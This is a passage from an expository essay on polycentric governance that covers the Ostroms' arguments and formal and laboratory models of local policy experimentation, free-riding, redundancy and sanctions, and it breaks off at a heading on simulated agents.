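Vincent Ostrom's account of how a polycentric order collapses begins with the cost of winning elections. He relied on Moisei Ostrogorski, an early student of party machines, who had observed that appealing to more than about 100,000 people is expensive. Anyone whose regular business is choosing candidates and running campaigns therefore has an advantage over a citizen who runs for office alone. But the organizer has to cover his costs. He can do so most easily if the officials he helped elect use government power to benefit him, so he needs officials who take his orders.

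If the boss fills the council, the courts and the prosecutor's office with such people, the order is only formally polycentric. A resident can still take a complaint to several offices, but she will get the same answer at each.

Bosses captured several American cities and states in the late nineteenth century, but none captured the whole country. Vincent Ostrom attributed this to the number and overlap of American governments. A boss who controlled a city still faced state and federal decisions he could not dictate, and voters who wanted reform could seek it from those other governments. Ostrom therefore opposed proposals to give the United States disciplined national parties on the British model, which he thought would make it easier for one coalition to capture all of the country's governments.

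His British comparison is the weakest part of this account. He wrote that official secrecy made British governments "virtually immune to public scandals", but nine years earlier the Profumo affair had forced a minister of war to resign. British voters had also removed governing parties in 1964 and 1970. As Ostrom's own emphasis on honest elections implies, a party that controls both the cabinet and Parliament is much less like a boss if it can lose the next election.

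### A checklist

According to Ostrom, four other parts of society must already be polycentric before local public services can be. Put as questions, his preconditions make a checklist:

1. Markets: can people start firms and trade under secure property rights and contracts, so that prices give everyone a public measure of value?
2. Courts: do judges and lawyers work independently of any one superior, and give reasons that others can examine and challenge?
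3. Constitution: do general rules limit even the strongest officials, can people outside those officials' control enforce the rules, and does changing them take more than the officials' own decision?
4. Party competition: can rivals contest honest elections, and do some centers remain outside the control of any one boss or coalition?

Aligica and Tarko conjecture from Ostrom's discussion that dispersing power in one of these areas creates pressure to disperse it in the others, and that concentrated power spreads in the same way. If they are right, an order that passes three of the tests may still be at risk, because failure in the fourth area may undermine the rest. For example, captured courts can soon protect a captured election. The checklist is incomplete, however, because an order could pass all four tests without anyone measuring what its policies achieve.

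### Two charges against the theory

Critics called the 1961 argument a "market model". Vincent Ostrom answered that he would reject such a model himself, because attempts to sell public goods to individual buyers fail. He also expected some competition among producers to do harm, and some agencies to cooperate in raiding the public treasury. He hoped the people they injured would complain to other officials, a remedy that depends on the courts and elections in the checklist.

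Others accused Ostrom of defending the status quo. He replied that any successful theory explains why existing arrangements persist, but that it should also predict what would happen if people changed them. His own proposals called for substantial changes. He wanted neighborhoods in the largest cities to have their own governments, because one resident among a million has little influence and the poorest have the least. He gave the national government responsibility for addressing poverty, arguing that its economic policies had caused inflation that hurt people with little bargaining power.

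He was less convincing about inequality between local governments. To show that suburbs are not always richer than central cities, he cited Baldwin Park, a poor suburb of Los Angeles that had much less taxable property per schoolchild than the city did. The example corrects a stereotype, but it also supports the critics' underlying complaint, because when each district taxes its own property, a poor district has less money for each child whether it is a suburb or not.

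### Who checks the conditions?

Elinor Ostrom later developed the argument that many governments can run many experiments. The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson raised a difficulty for all such arguments in their book *The Priority of Democracy* (2011), and restated it in *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (2013), a reply to critics. Markets produce efficient results only under restrictive conditions, which prevent some traders from having much more influence than others. But traders have no particular reason to consider how their actions affect those conditions, and a firm that can weaken its rivals may do so. Knight and Johnson said the same is true of other decentralized institutions. Somebody must therefore check whether the conditions still hold, and change the institution if they do not.

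Knight and Johnson gave democracy the task of choosing and monitoring institutions. In their scheme, a society can leave some matters to markets, courts or expert agencies, while citizens argue and vote about which institution should handle which matter. Ansell (2013), in *The Political Consequences of Learning*, summarized the scheme as one in which stable majorities select institutions and regular elections allow voters to monitor those choices. Knight and Johnson argued that democracy suits the job because every vote produces losers, who have a reason to watch how the winners' institution performs and to reopen the question. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Dissent Is the Health of the Democratic State*, his review of Knight and Johnson's book, added that markets and courts are especially bad at monitoring themselves.

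The Ostroms could agree with much of this. In 1991 Vincent Ostrom warned that polycentric orders are vulnerable to participants who seek dominance, and that courts damage a competitive market if they enforce price-fixing agreements as valid contracts. He considered open public discussion central to any federal system that can correct its errors. Elinor Ostrom endorsed Knight and Johnson's 2011 book and praised them for stressing that democracy "does not just work by itself".

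The Ostroms would disagree with Knight and Johnson about where monitoring should end. A national majority that can redraw the powers of every other center is the single final authority that Vincent Ostrom feared, and a boss or coalition that captured it would control all the others. Knight and Johnson themselves emphasize that democracy, which monitors other institutions, depends on certain conditions, so someone must monitor it too. Vermeule (2013) pressed them on related dangers in *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*. By their account, he argued that voters might take over decisions they had meant to leave to others, or might vote to end democracy altogether. Knight and Johnson answered that the losers would resist. The Ostroms could add that losers resist more effectively when they can still turn to an independent court or a state government.

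One of Knight and Johnson's own examples supports this reply. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, activists persuaded American health agencies to change how they tested and approved antiviral drugs. The activists were a small, angry minority outside the agencies, and they did not wait for an electoral majority to agree with them. This kind of monitoring requires free speech and officials who can be made to listen, but not a single body with final authority.

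The reply leaves a problem that the 1961 article helps to explain. Knowing whether the whole order is working benefits every center, including those that did nothing to find out, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others, as the ten cities did with their smog. Manor also argues that political experiments yield causal knowledge only if someone plans for controls. Three water districts that changed their rules in different years and metered water in different ways might learn very little from one another. They would learn more if a common office paid for identical meters and scheduled when each district's new rules began. The office would need money and some authority over measurement, but not the power to choose the districts' rules.

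## Formal arguments about parallel trials, copying and incentives

Identical meters and a common schedule help water districts learn from their trials, but the districts must first run trials and survive the ones that go wrong. Elinor Ostrom thought governments run trials all the time, because nobody can predict the effects of a new rule.

Elinor Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, supported this view with arithmetic about common-pool resources, such as fisheries or groundwater, which are hard to fence off and which people deplete by using. She divided the situation of people who share such a resource into seven components, including who takes part, what each person may do, what they know and what they gain or give up. Rules can change every component. If people consider only five possible changes to each, they have 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations to analyze. (The article misprints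 the figure as 75,525.) The real choice is wider, because field researchers had found at least 25 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and more than 100 about what users may do with it. Replacing two of the fives with 25 and 100 gives about 7.8 million combinations.

Neither a ministry nor the fishers could analyze them all. If a hundred villages each tried a new combination every year, without ever repeating one another, they would need about 780 years to try the smaller number. The count is a good reason to distrust anyone, in a village or a capital, who claims to have found the best rules, but it does not show that many groups experimenting at once will do better than one.

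Ostrom relied on two further arguments. The first is that fishers notice quickly when their own catch changes, so they learn the effects of a rule sooner than a distant official does. The second is that a single authority tends to change the rules everywhere at once, so its mistakes are large. She granted that a central government can run pilot programs, but thought it usually does so to find one set of rules for its whole territory.

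### Three fisheries

Elinor Ostrom, in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, gave a numerical example of the argument about large mistakes. She imagined several fisheries along a coast, where any change of rules has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If one agency governs the whole coast, the chance of a coast-wide failure is also 1 in 10. If three independent authorities govern it, a coast-wide failure happens only when all three fail together. Ostrom put the chance of that at 1/10², or 1 in 100, but this is the figure for two authorities. The figure for three is 1/10³, or 1 in 1,000, which strengthens her conclusion. In the 1999 article she discusses the same benefit without giving numbers.

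The full set of outcomes for three fisheries shows more clearly what the division achieves.

| Fisheries that fail | One authority | Three independent authorities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72.9% |
| One | 0% | 24.3% |
| Two | 0% | 2.7% |
| All three | 10% | 0.1% |

The average number of failures is 0.3 in both columns, so three authorities fail just as often as one does. Having three makes a failure somewhere more likely, but they rarely all fail at once. This matters a great deal if a fishing town can survive a bad year with help from its neighbors but a whole coast cannot. It also helps people learn, because in 99.9 percent of cases at least one authority has a rule that works, and the others can look at it.

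Ostrom attached two distinct conditions to the example. The authorities had to be "genuinely independent", and the fisheries had to be "relatively separable". The numbers change a great deal if either condition fails.

Whether authorities fail independently depends on what causes their errors. Suppose that all three authorities rely on one institute's survey of fish stocks, and that the survey is wrong one year in twenty. In those years they all fail. In the other years each has a separate risk of about 5.3 percent, so its total risk is still 10 percent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5 percent, which is fifty times the figure for independent authorities. Thirty authorities would still fail together 5 percent of the time, so a second survey would protect the coast better than 27 more authorities. Polanyi's twenty funders have the same weakness because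 they all follow the same scientific opinion.

Separability concerns the effects of error. Suppose that three authorities can each let shellfish farmers bring in a foreign species of crab, that each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly admitting a harmful one, and that a harmful crab will spread along the entire coast. The coast stays free of the crab only if all three judge correctly, so the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. With ten authorities it is 65.1 percent. Three authorities would each have to cut their error rate to about 3.5 percent to match the 10 percent risk of a single authority. A shared cause of error lowers the risk here, because more of the mistakes coincide. If half of each authority's chance of error comes from the same faulty survey, the risk with three authorities falls to about 19 percent.

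In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could try "novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". That is true of the fisheries but would not be true of the crab. Ostrom knew that local experiments often do put other places at risk. She quoted James Acheson and his colleagues, who reported that fisheries scientists see no point in protecting a species in one zone if it then moves into another where people may catch it. She did not accept that this called for uniform national rules, but she listed a similar difficulty among the limits of purely local government, and it was one of her reasons for wanting larger governments to overlap with the local ones.

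### When everyone must agree

The obvious way to keep out the crab is to let farmers import it only if all three authorities approve. This rule lowers the risk of admitting a harmful species but raises the risk of refusing a harmless one. Suppose each authority, judging independently, approves 10 percent of harmful species and refuses 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Decision rule | Harmful species admitted | Harmless species refused |
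|---|---|---|
| Any one authority may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

In engineering, components work in parallel when any one of them is enough, and in series when all of them are needed. Ostrom's confidence in redundancy, or having more than one center able to do the same task, came from political scientists who had applied this reasoning to public agencies. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication, which reformers treated as waste, can make an organization more reliable than any of its parts, and Jonathan Bendor later wrote a book about parallel systems in government. Larry Heimann used the distinction between parallel and serial checks to study NASA and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one.

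None of these arrangements is the most reliable for every purpose. If the two errors are equally bad and harmful and harmless species are equally common, requiring two approvals is best. If a harmful crab would destroy every fishery on the coast, the region should probably require all three and accept that farmers will lose some good opportunities.

Joint approval also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. When an authority wrongly admits a crab, people see the damage and can change their procedure, but when it wrongly refuses one, nobody finds out that the crab was harmless. Officials who need everyone's consent therefore get evidence mostly about wrongful approvals, and may go on refusing good proposals for years. This is an argument for reserving joint approval for actions whose harm would spread and letting centers take other actions alone.

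### Waiting for the neighbor to try

Officials who can watch a neighbor's trial have a reason to delay their own, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Susan Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, began the formal study of this problem by asking whether a federal system encourages politicians seeking reelection to innovate. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, credit her with showing that uncoordinated local governments may free-ride by leaving the risk to others, or waste effort by duplicating one another's trials. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, describes her model more narrowly, as one in which politicians gain by outperforming their neighbors but do not plan around what the neighbors will do. His own model includes such planning.

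For example, two water districts can each try a new recycling scheme that has an even chance of working. If it works, it saves the district $10 million in each of two years. If it fails, the district loses $18 million in the first year and then drops it. A district that waits gains nothing in the first year, but in the second it can copy a neighbor's success at no cost. The table gives each district's average gain in millions of dollars, with the first district's listed first.

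| | Second district tries | Second district waits |
|---|---|---|
| First district tries | 3.5, 3.5 | 1, 5 |
| First district waits | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

When both districts try a scheme, each loses $4 million on average in the first year. Three times in four, at least one scheme works, and each district gains $10 million in the second year. The average net gain per district is therefore $7.5 million − $4 million = $3.5 million.

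A district that expects its neighbor to try will wait, because waiting then yields 5 and trying yields 3.5. If it expects the neighbor to wait, it will try, because a lone trial yields 1 and waiting yields 0. If the districts can predict each other, exactly one of them tries, although they would gain more in total if both did (7 rather than 6). If they cannot, each may wait, hoping the other will try. Trying and waiting are equally good for a district when its neighbor tries 40 percent of the time. If both districts independently try that often, neither tries 36 percent of the time.

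The incentive to wait depends on how useful the neighbor's result is. If differences in soil or climate mean that a copied scheme saves less than $4 million a year instead of the full $10 million, each district does better by running its own trial, whatever the other does. Free-riding is therefore most tempting between similar places, which could also learn the most from one another.

### What a central government would do instead

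A single government in charge of both water districts would count the benefit to both and run two trials. Whether real central governments do this depends partly on whether they can treat districts differently. Strumpf assumed they cannot. His model has two regions, two periods, a policy with a known payoff and a new policy with an uncertain one. Local governments choose separately, while a central government must choose the same policy for both regions. Setting aside policies that look extremely good or bad from the start, he found that the central government experiments more only if the new policy's payoffs in the two regions are strongly positively correlated. Having more local governments also favors central experimentation, because each one then has more neighbors whose trials it can wait for.

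Strumpf's result changes in favor of local governments when there are several new policies. Each local government may then try a different one, because it learns more that way than by repeating a neighbor's trial. A central government that must act uniformly can test only one policy at a time.

Cai and Treisman object that central governments treat regions differently all the time. A survey in 2003 counted more than 100 local pilot schemes that the British government had run in the previous five years, and its author worried that officials would run out of places unaffected by earlier pilots. Even the Soviet government ran local trials. In the 1970s it let Eduard Shevardnadze, the party leader in Georgia, introduce Hungarian-style farm reforms, which later became a model for the whole country. Ostrom's example of a single authority that changes every fishery at once is therefore a special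 case.

In Cai and Treisman's own model, three districts have equal numbers of voters, and candidates promise either the existing policy or a trial for each district. When each district elects its own government, there is usually too little experimentation, for the reasons in the payoff table. A central government usually experiments at least as much. It often experiments too much, because a national candidate needs to win only two of the three districts and can offer those two the results of a trial in the third.

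Suppose that the recycling scheme works only one time in five. The district that tries it can expect to lose $10.4 million over two years, and each of the other two can expect to gain $2 million by copying the scheme if it works. Together, the three districts can expect to lose $6.4 million, and no district would run the trial for itself. But a candidate who promises to run it in one district pleases a majority, because the other two districts expect to gain. Cai and Treisman also describe how a country can run too few trials. When a trial is risky but worth running everywhere, voters in the winning coalition may prefer to let the other districts take the risk alone.

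They also disagree with Strumpf about the variety of trials. In their model, local governments all try the policy that looks most promising, while a central government spreads its trials over different policies. Whether local governments all make the same choice presumably depends on how much better the favorite looks than the rest. If several options look about equally good, a district loses little by trying one that its neighbor has not.

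Cai and Treisman's comparison leaves out what Vincent Ostrom considered the main weakness of central government, which is that subordinates distort their reports to please superiors. They treat the central government as a single person who sees the true result of every trial. They also acknowledge that they ignore possible local advantages in information and in carrying out policies. Their argument refutes the claim that only many governments can run many trials, but it leaves open whether a central government would find out what its trials had achieved.

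Other assumptions about politicians lead to other results. Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, found that decentralization produces more learning about policies only if the districts are sufficiently alike, which is nearly the reverse of Strumpf's condition. The two measures differ, since Strumpf counted trials and Cheng and Li looked at what people learn from them, but theory still does not settle whether similar districts favor local or central experimentation. In *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005), politicians who hope for federal office use new policies to show voters how able they are. This ambition can outweigh the temptation to wait, so local governments may innovate more than a unitary system would.

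*The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* provides some evidence on how reelection affects willingness to take such risks. It studies American governors in the years around the 1996 welfare reform. Governors with strong electoral support were less likely to experiment than those with little, and term-limited governors experimented more than those seeking reelection. Both findings fit the idea that a politician with a safe seat has more to lose from a failed trial than to gain from a successful one. They suggest that far fewer than all fifty governors may be willing to take a risk in any given year.

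### Trials designed to be useless to others

In the models so far, governments run too few trials or run them in the wrong places. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (working paper 2013, journal version 2015), Callander and Harstad let each government choose what to test as well as whether to test it. They found that local governments may also try the wrong policies.

Their model has two districts that want somewhat different policies. For instance, one may want a more redistributive health reform than the other. Policies lie along a line, and the districts' favorites are a distance *h* apart. Events then take place in this order:

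1. Each district picks the version of the policy that it will develop.
2. Each decides whether to pay a cost *k* for a trial, which succeeds with probability *p* and makes that version worth 1 more.
3. Each sees both results and adopts one of the two versions. A district that adopts a version some distance from its favorite pays a penalty, which rises more and more steeply as the distance grows.

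Callander and Harstad assume that one trial's success does not depend on the other's, and that a district can copy a success perfectly. They also assume that a trial's probability of success, *p*, exceeds its cost, *k*, so a district gains from running one if its neighbor does not. If the neighbor is testing an identical version, a second trial helps the district only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. This happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which they assume is less than *k*, so the second trial is not worth its cost to the district.

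Two districts that wanted the best joint result would each test a version slightly closer to the other's favorite, so that either could use the other's success. When the districts are fairly similar but not nearly identical, each instead moves its trial past its own favorite and away from its neighbor's, so that the neighbor will not want to copy it and will have to run a trial too.

Callander and Harstad work through an example in which *p* is 1/3, *k* is 1/4 and the penalty is the square of the distance. For districts whose favorites are 0.3 apart, their formulas give the following results.

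| | Distance between the two trials | Average payoff per district |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint choice | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Districts choose separately | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| A center later imposes one policy on both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

In this example, districts can do better when they differ more. Two districts whose favorites are 0.5 apart each test their own favorite and average 0.25. Two identical districts average 0.21, because only one of them experiments.

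The last row of the table describes what a central government could add. The districts run their own trials, without orders from the center, and after they have seen the results, the median voter of the whole country picks one of the two policies for both. The economists call this government clumsy, because once the trials are over it is always better to let each district choose for itself. But the prospect of a common policy turns the trials into a tournament. A district that does nothing may have to adopt its neighbor's policy even if that policy has failed, so each district has more reason to find a successful one of its own.

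This works only within narrow limits. If trials succeed at least half the time, separate choice is better, because the center may replace a district's successful policy with its neighbor's. Separate choice is also always better when the number of districts is at least 1/*p*. In the example 1/*p* is three, so the center's advantage disappears as soon as a third district joins, and most federations have more than a handful of members. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander called the center's role guidance and "not a power grab", which understates the power of a government that imposes one policy on everybody.

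Callander and Harstad's other proposal, to make a district that copies a success pay the one that discovered it, seems more useful. The payment gives a district more reason to try first and less reason to make its trial unattractive. They found that when the payment is set correctly, separate districts can reach the best joint result, which a center that imposes one policy never can. In the example, a payment worth about 5 percent of a success is enough for both districts to try the policies they prefer. In the earlier case of the two water districts, the copier would have to pay $3 million out of its $10 million saving to make both of them try.

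They also found that making results easier to copy can do harm if nobody pays for them. Publishing every result in full makes each trial more useful but makes people less willing to run one. Without payments, the two districts in the example do best when a copier obtains only about 84 percent of the value of its neighbor's success.

### When many searchers find more than one

Free-riding matters only if parallel search finds something that a single searcher would miss. In *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*, Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) used mathematical and computational models to study organizations whose subunits search for policies in parallel and then combine their findings. They concluded that the benefits of this method first grow and then shrink as the problem becomes harder.

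A calculation much simpler than their models gives the same pattern, in which more searchers help most when a competent attempt often fails but has a fair chance of success. If one searcher finds a good policy 95 percent of the time, three independent searchers will almost always find one, but the gain is only 5 percentage points. If one searcher's chance is 40 percent, three will succeed 78 percent of the time, a gain of 38 points. If it is 1 percent, three will succeed only about 3 percent of the time.

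Strumpf points out that Kollman and colleagues gave each government a method of search without asking why it would search at all, so no government in their models waits for a neighbor to search first. Cai and Treisman object that a central government could order its own agents to search in parallel by different methods, so they read the models as comparing two strategies that any government could adopt. The objection is fair, but it assumes that a center would tolerate several agencies working on the same problem in different ways, which the reformers who wanted a single metropolitan government regarded as waste.

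Parallel search also requires each searcher to be able to test a whole solution. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi found that when the parts of a problem depend on one another in complex ways, trial and error in a decentralized structure is very unlikely ever to produce the best solution.

For example, suppose one agency sets a fishery's season and another sets the mesh size of its nets. Under the old rules the catch is worth $5 million a year. It would be worth $8 million if both rules changed, but only $3 million if either changed alone. Each agency experiments separately, sees the catch lose value and goes back to its old rule. Both judge their own results correctly, but they never try the better combination. A single authority in control of both rules could try it, and so could two agencies that agreed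 to change together.

This matters for polycentric orders because many of them divide functions as well as duplicating them. Three fishery authorities with full control over their own stretches of coast can test three combinations of rules, but if three agencies each control one rule for the whole coast, they have to bargain with one another to test a new combination. Overlap that protects people from a powerful official can therefore leave no one with the authority to run a complete trial. If rules work in combination, as Elinor Ostrom argued, local users have a reason to want control over several rules at once.

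### Conditions that work against each other

Together, the models support having many centers when mistakes stay local, different centers err for different reasons, others can see the results, and whoever tries first is rewarded. A system that meets only the first two conditions may learn little, because the fisheries may be safe from a common disaster while every authority waits for its neighbor to try something first. Many visible, rewarded trials can still be dangerous if any one of them could cause a common disaster, such as by releasing the crab.

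All four conditions are hard to keep in place at once. Open results weaken the reward for going first unless copiers pay or a common fund bears part of the loss when a trial fails. Copying also removes the differences that protected the coast. Suppose one of the three fisheries finds an excellent rule and the other two adopt it. If there is then a 1 in 10 chance that a change in the sea will make that rule fail, the risk of all three fisheries collapsing together is back at 10 percent, the same as under a single authority.

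The coast would be safer if one fishery kept a different rule, even a somewhat worse one. But that fishery would give up part of its catch every year to protect the other two. Without compensation, it has no more reason to do this than a water district has to run the first trial. A region that wants to keep learning may therefore have to pay some of its members to keep different rules.

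## Laboratory and simulated experiments

The fishers and water districts in these formal models do whatever benefits them most. In laboratory experiments, researchers can test whether real people behave this way and measure how close a group comes to the best possible outcome.

### Eight people and a common pool

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, simulated a common-pool resource with tokens. In each round, eight students divided their tokens between two "markets". One paid a fixed five cents per token. The other worked like a fishery, in which every extra token invested lowered the return on all the rest. After each round, the students learned how much the group had invested in the pool but not who had invested.

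Elinor Ostrom gives the payoff formula in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). A student who has *e* tokens and puts *x* of them into the pool earns *w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*), where *w* is the fixed return, *X* is the group's total investment and *F*(*X*) is the pool's yield. A student who adds a token keeps the return on it, but the added token lowers the return on every token in the pool, and the other seven students bear most of that loss. Game theory therefore predicts that each student will invest 8 tokens, or 64 in all, although the group would earn most with 36.

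Because the yield is quadratic, the pool's advantage over the fixed market is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the number of tokens the group invests in the pool. This product peaks at 1,296 when the group invests 36 tokens, then falls to 512 at 64 tokens and zero at 72. If the prediction of 64 tokens is right, groups should capture about 40 percent of the possible gain.

Groups with 10 tokens per person earned 37 percent of the possible gain from the pool. Groups with 25 tokens per person averaged −3 percent, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring the pool. Few students invested the predicted 8 tokens. Many used a rule of thumb: they invested more in the pool when it had just paid over five cents a token and less when it had not. Investment rose until the return collapsed, then fell, then rose again. These students varied their behavior, observed the result and corrected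 it, as learners should. But each could judge only whether the pool had paid better than the alternative, and mutual adjustment alone left the groups far from the best outcome.

The researchers then changed the rules. The table gives results that Ostrom later summarized for groups with 25 tokens per person.

| Rules | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | — |
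| Discussion before every round | 62% | — |
| Fines without discussion | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Students mostly kept the promises they made in discussion, even though nobody enforced them. With 10 tokens each, they broke an agreement in only 19 of 368 opportunities and earned nearly all of the possible gain. They broke 13 percent of their promises when they had 25 tokens each, which made cheating more tempting. When the total was too high, the group scolded the cheater without knowing who it was, and that person tended to return to the agreed level.

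A student had to pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone, who then lost between 10 and 80 cents. A selfish player would never pay to punish, because everyone shares the benefit. The students punished so often that they lost what they had gained, and a few of the fines fell on people who had invested little, apparently as revenge. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) describes the same pattern in experiments where people contribute to a common fund. Individual punishment raises contributions but usually yields little or no net gain.

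For the last row of the table, the researchers recalled experienced students and let six groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups agreed on an investment and a fine, and their members broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time. The two groups that reached no agreement captured 56 percent of the gain, with a defection rate of 42 percent. But because the groups made their own choices, those that agreed on a fine might have cooperated well without one. Six groups are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

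Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment*, object that the same people stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so even selfish players may have benefited from cooperating. The objection is a good reason not to treat the results as proof of unselfishness, but it matters less for self-government, since people who share a groundwater basin also stay together and build reputations.

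Ostrom's Nobel lecture also describes experiments with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, participants could talk before deciding how much time to spend harvesting. In five others, the experimenters announced a rule that limited everyone to the best amount, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. Villagers under the outside rule harvested more than those who could talk. This comparison is closer to the dispute between local and central government, but the outside rule was weakly enforced. Inspecting half the harvesters might have made it much more effective.

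All these experiments test self-government within one group, which is a single center of decision. They show that people can notice a broken agreement and correct it, and that some can design their own penalties. A polycentric order needs centers with these abilities. But the students learned how the pool worked from their instructions, whereas fishers have to discover how fishing affects their fishery. Since no group saw another's results, the two groups without an agreement could not copy the four that had one.

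### Choosing between two sets of rules

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people could compare two sets of rules and move between them. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment and several follow-ups. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports an exact replication of the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories.

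Twelve people played for 30 rounds, and at the start of each round everyone chose one of two communities. Members of each community received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. In a community of ten, each contributed token returned only 0.16 tokens to its giver. Everybody then received 20 more tokens. In one community the round ended there. In the other, members could give up a token to add one to another member's earnings or subtract three from them. If nobody spent tokens on changing others' earnings, each member earned 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributed all 20 tokens, and 40 when nobody contributed. Participants saw the contributions and earnings in both communities before choosing again.

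The 2006 experiment, with 84 participants, gave these averages:

| | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the community with sanctions | 37% | 93% |
| Contribution there | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| Contribution in the other community | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Earnings with sanctions | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Earnings in the other community | 44.3 | 41.9 |

By the end, almost everyone had moved to the community with sanctions, where the threat of punishment had made actual punishment largely unnecessary. But anyone who copied the higher earners would at first have chosen the community without sanctions, whose members averaged 42.6 tokens before the fifth round, compared with 36.7 in the community with sanctions. Gürerk credits the survival of the community with sanctions to people with a strong disposition to cooperate, who contributed heavily and punished those who did not. A rule whose drawbacks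 appear before its benefits can look like a failure to people who judge it early, and it will survive only if somebody persists with it.

Lo Iacono and colleagues confirmed the main result on all their criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants had chosen sanctions by the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the final difference in earnings could have been due to chance. Between 53 and 69 percent of participants chose sanctions in the first round, depending on the laboratory, so the initial reluctance did not reappear. The early losses occurred again in every laboratory, and in Valencia the community with sanctions overtook the other only after the tenth round. The researchers warn against extending the result to places with different cultural traditions.

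This experiment tests whether people can observe and judge different rules and act on that judgment by leaving. It does not test whether they can invent rules, because the experimenters wrote both sets. People moved between the communities, but neither community adopted the other's rules. Participants could move freely between rounds and had complete, accurate figures to guide them. A resident of a California suburb comparing water districts has neither advantage.

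In follow-up work, Gürerk offered rewards and punishments separately. The community with only punishments did as well as the one with both, while the one with only rewards did poorly. The original participants had moved to a successful combination without needing to know which part of it worked, and finding that out took a separate, controlled comparison. A government that copied the combination might keep an expensive system of rewards for no reason.

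In the other follow-up, Gürerk gave new participants a record of how earlier groups had fared with punishments. The newcomers were less reluctant to join, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment. This is the best evidence in these experiments that one group's published results can help another, though the researchers had collected and summarized the record themselves.

### When a leader can exploit members

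Every member of Gürerk's community could punish, but governments usually give such powers to officials, who may use them for their own benefit. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, ask when the threat of losing members is enough to keep a leader honest. In their model, a larger group shares its costs among more people, but the leader then loses less when any one of them leaves.

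Each group has *m* members, including the leader, and pays a fixed cost κ every round, which the members split equally. An ordinary member also suffers a loss ℓ from giving up control over decisions. The leader can take an amount *d* from a member each round. Members cannot leave until a term of *L* rounds is over. After each round, the interaction continues with probability δ.

The minimum group size depends on when members do at least as well by joining as by staying alone. Someone who stays alone loses κ, while someone who joins a group of *m* members loses κ/*m* + ℓ. Joining an honest leader is therefore worthwhile if κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ, which gives *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ). In the main case, κ is 1 and ℓ is 0.6, so *m* must be at least 2.5, and the smallest workable group has three members.

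The maximum comes from the leader's choice, and the derivation has four steps:

1. Exploiting one member throughout a term brings the leader *d*(1 + δ + … + δ^(*L*−1)), which equals *d*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ).
2. At the end of the term, the member leaves with probability α, and nobody takes the vacant place.
3. The leader's share of the cost then rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1). The difference is κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)] per round, and the leader pays it in every later round. Its expected value at the start is αδ^*L*/(1 − δ) times that amount.
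4. The leader therefore has no reason to exploit anyone if *m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^*L*/[*d*(1 − δ^*L*)].

In the main case, *d* is 0.4, δ is 0.99, *L* is 5, and α is 1 because exploited members always leave. The right-hand side is about 48.5, so the limit is 7.48 members, or 7 in whole numbers. Exploiting one member gains the leader about 1.96 over a term. In a group of seven, the leader eventually loses 2.26 from that member's departure, so honesty is the better choice. The loss falls to 1.70 in a group of eight, which makes exploitation the better choice, and to 0.11 for a leader in charge of 30 people.

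Groups must therefore have between 3 and 7 members to be both worth joining and safe from exploitation. Thirty people must then form at least 5 groups (30/7, rounded up) and at most 10 (30/3). A single group of 30 would share costs best but give its leader the least reason to behave well. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors had argued that different services need governments of different sizes. This model gives a reason to have several governments even when the service is the same everywhere.

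The limit on safe group size depends heavily on how easily members can leave. If they can leave after every round, a group of 16 is still safe, but if they have to wait 20 rounds, the limit falls to 3. It falls from 7 to 5 if only half of exploited members detect the abuse and leave. With a higher loss of control, ℓ = 0.9, nobody would join a group smaller than ten, and no size satisfies both conditions, so having several centers does not solve the problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add that audits, legal penalties or members who leave together could keep a larger group accountable, so the limit applies only where individual departure is the sole restraint.

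They also cite an experiment with Chilean fishers that is broadly consistent with the model. The fishers often formed a single coalition of everyone when monitoring was cheap, and many smaller coalitions when there was no monitoring.

### Thirty simulated agents

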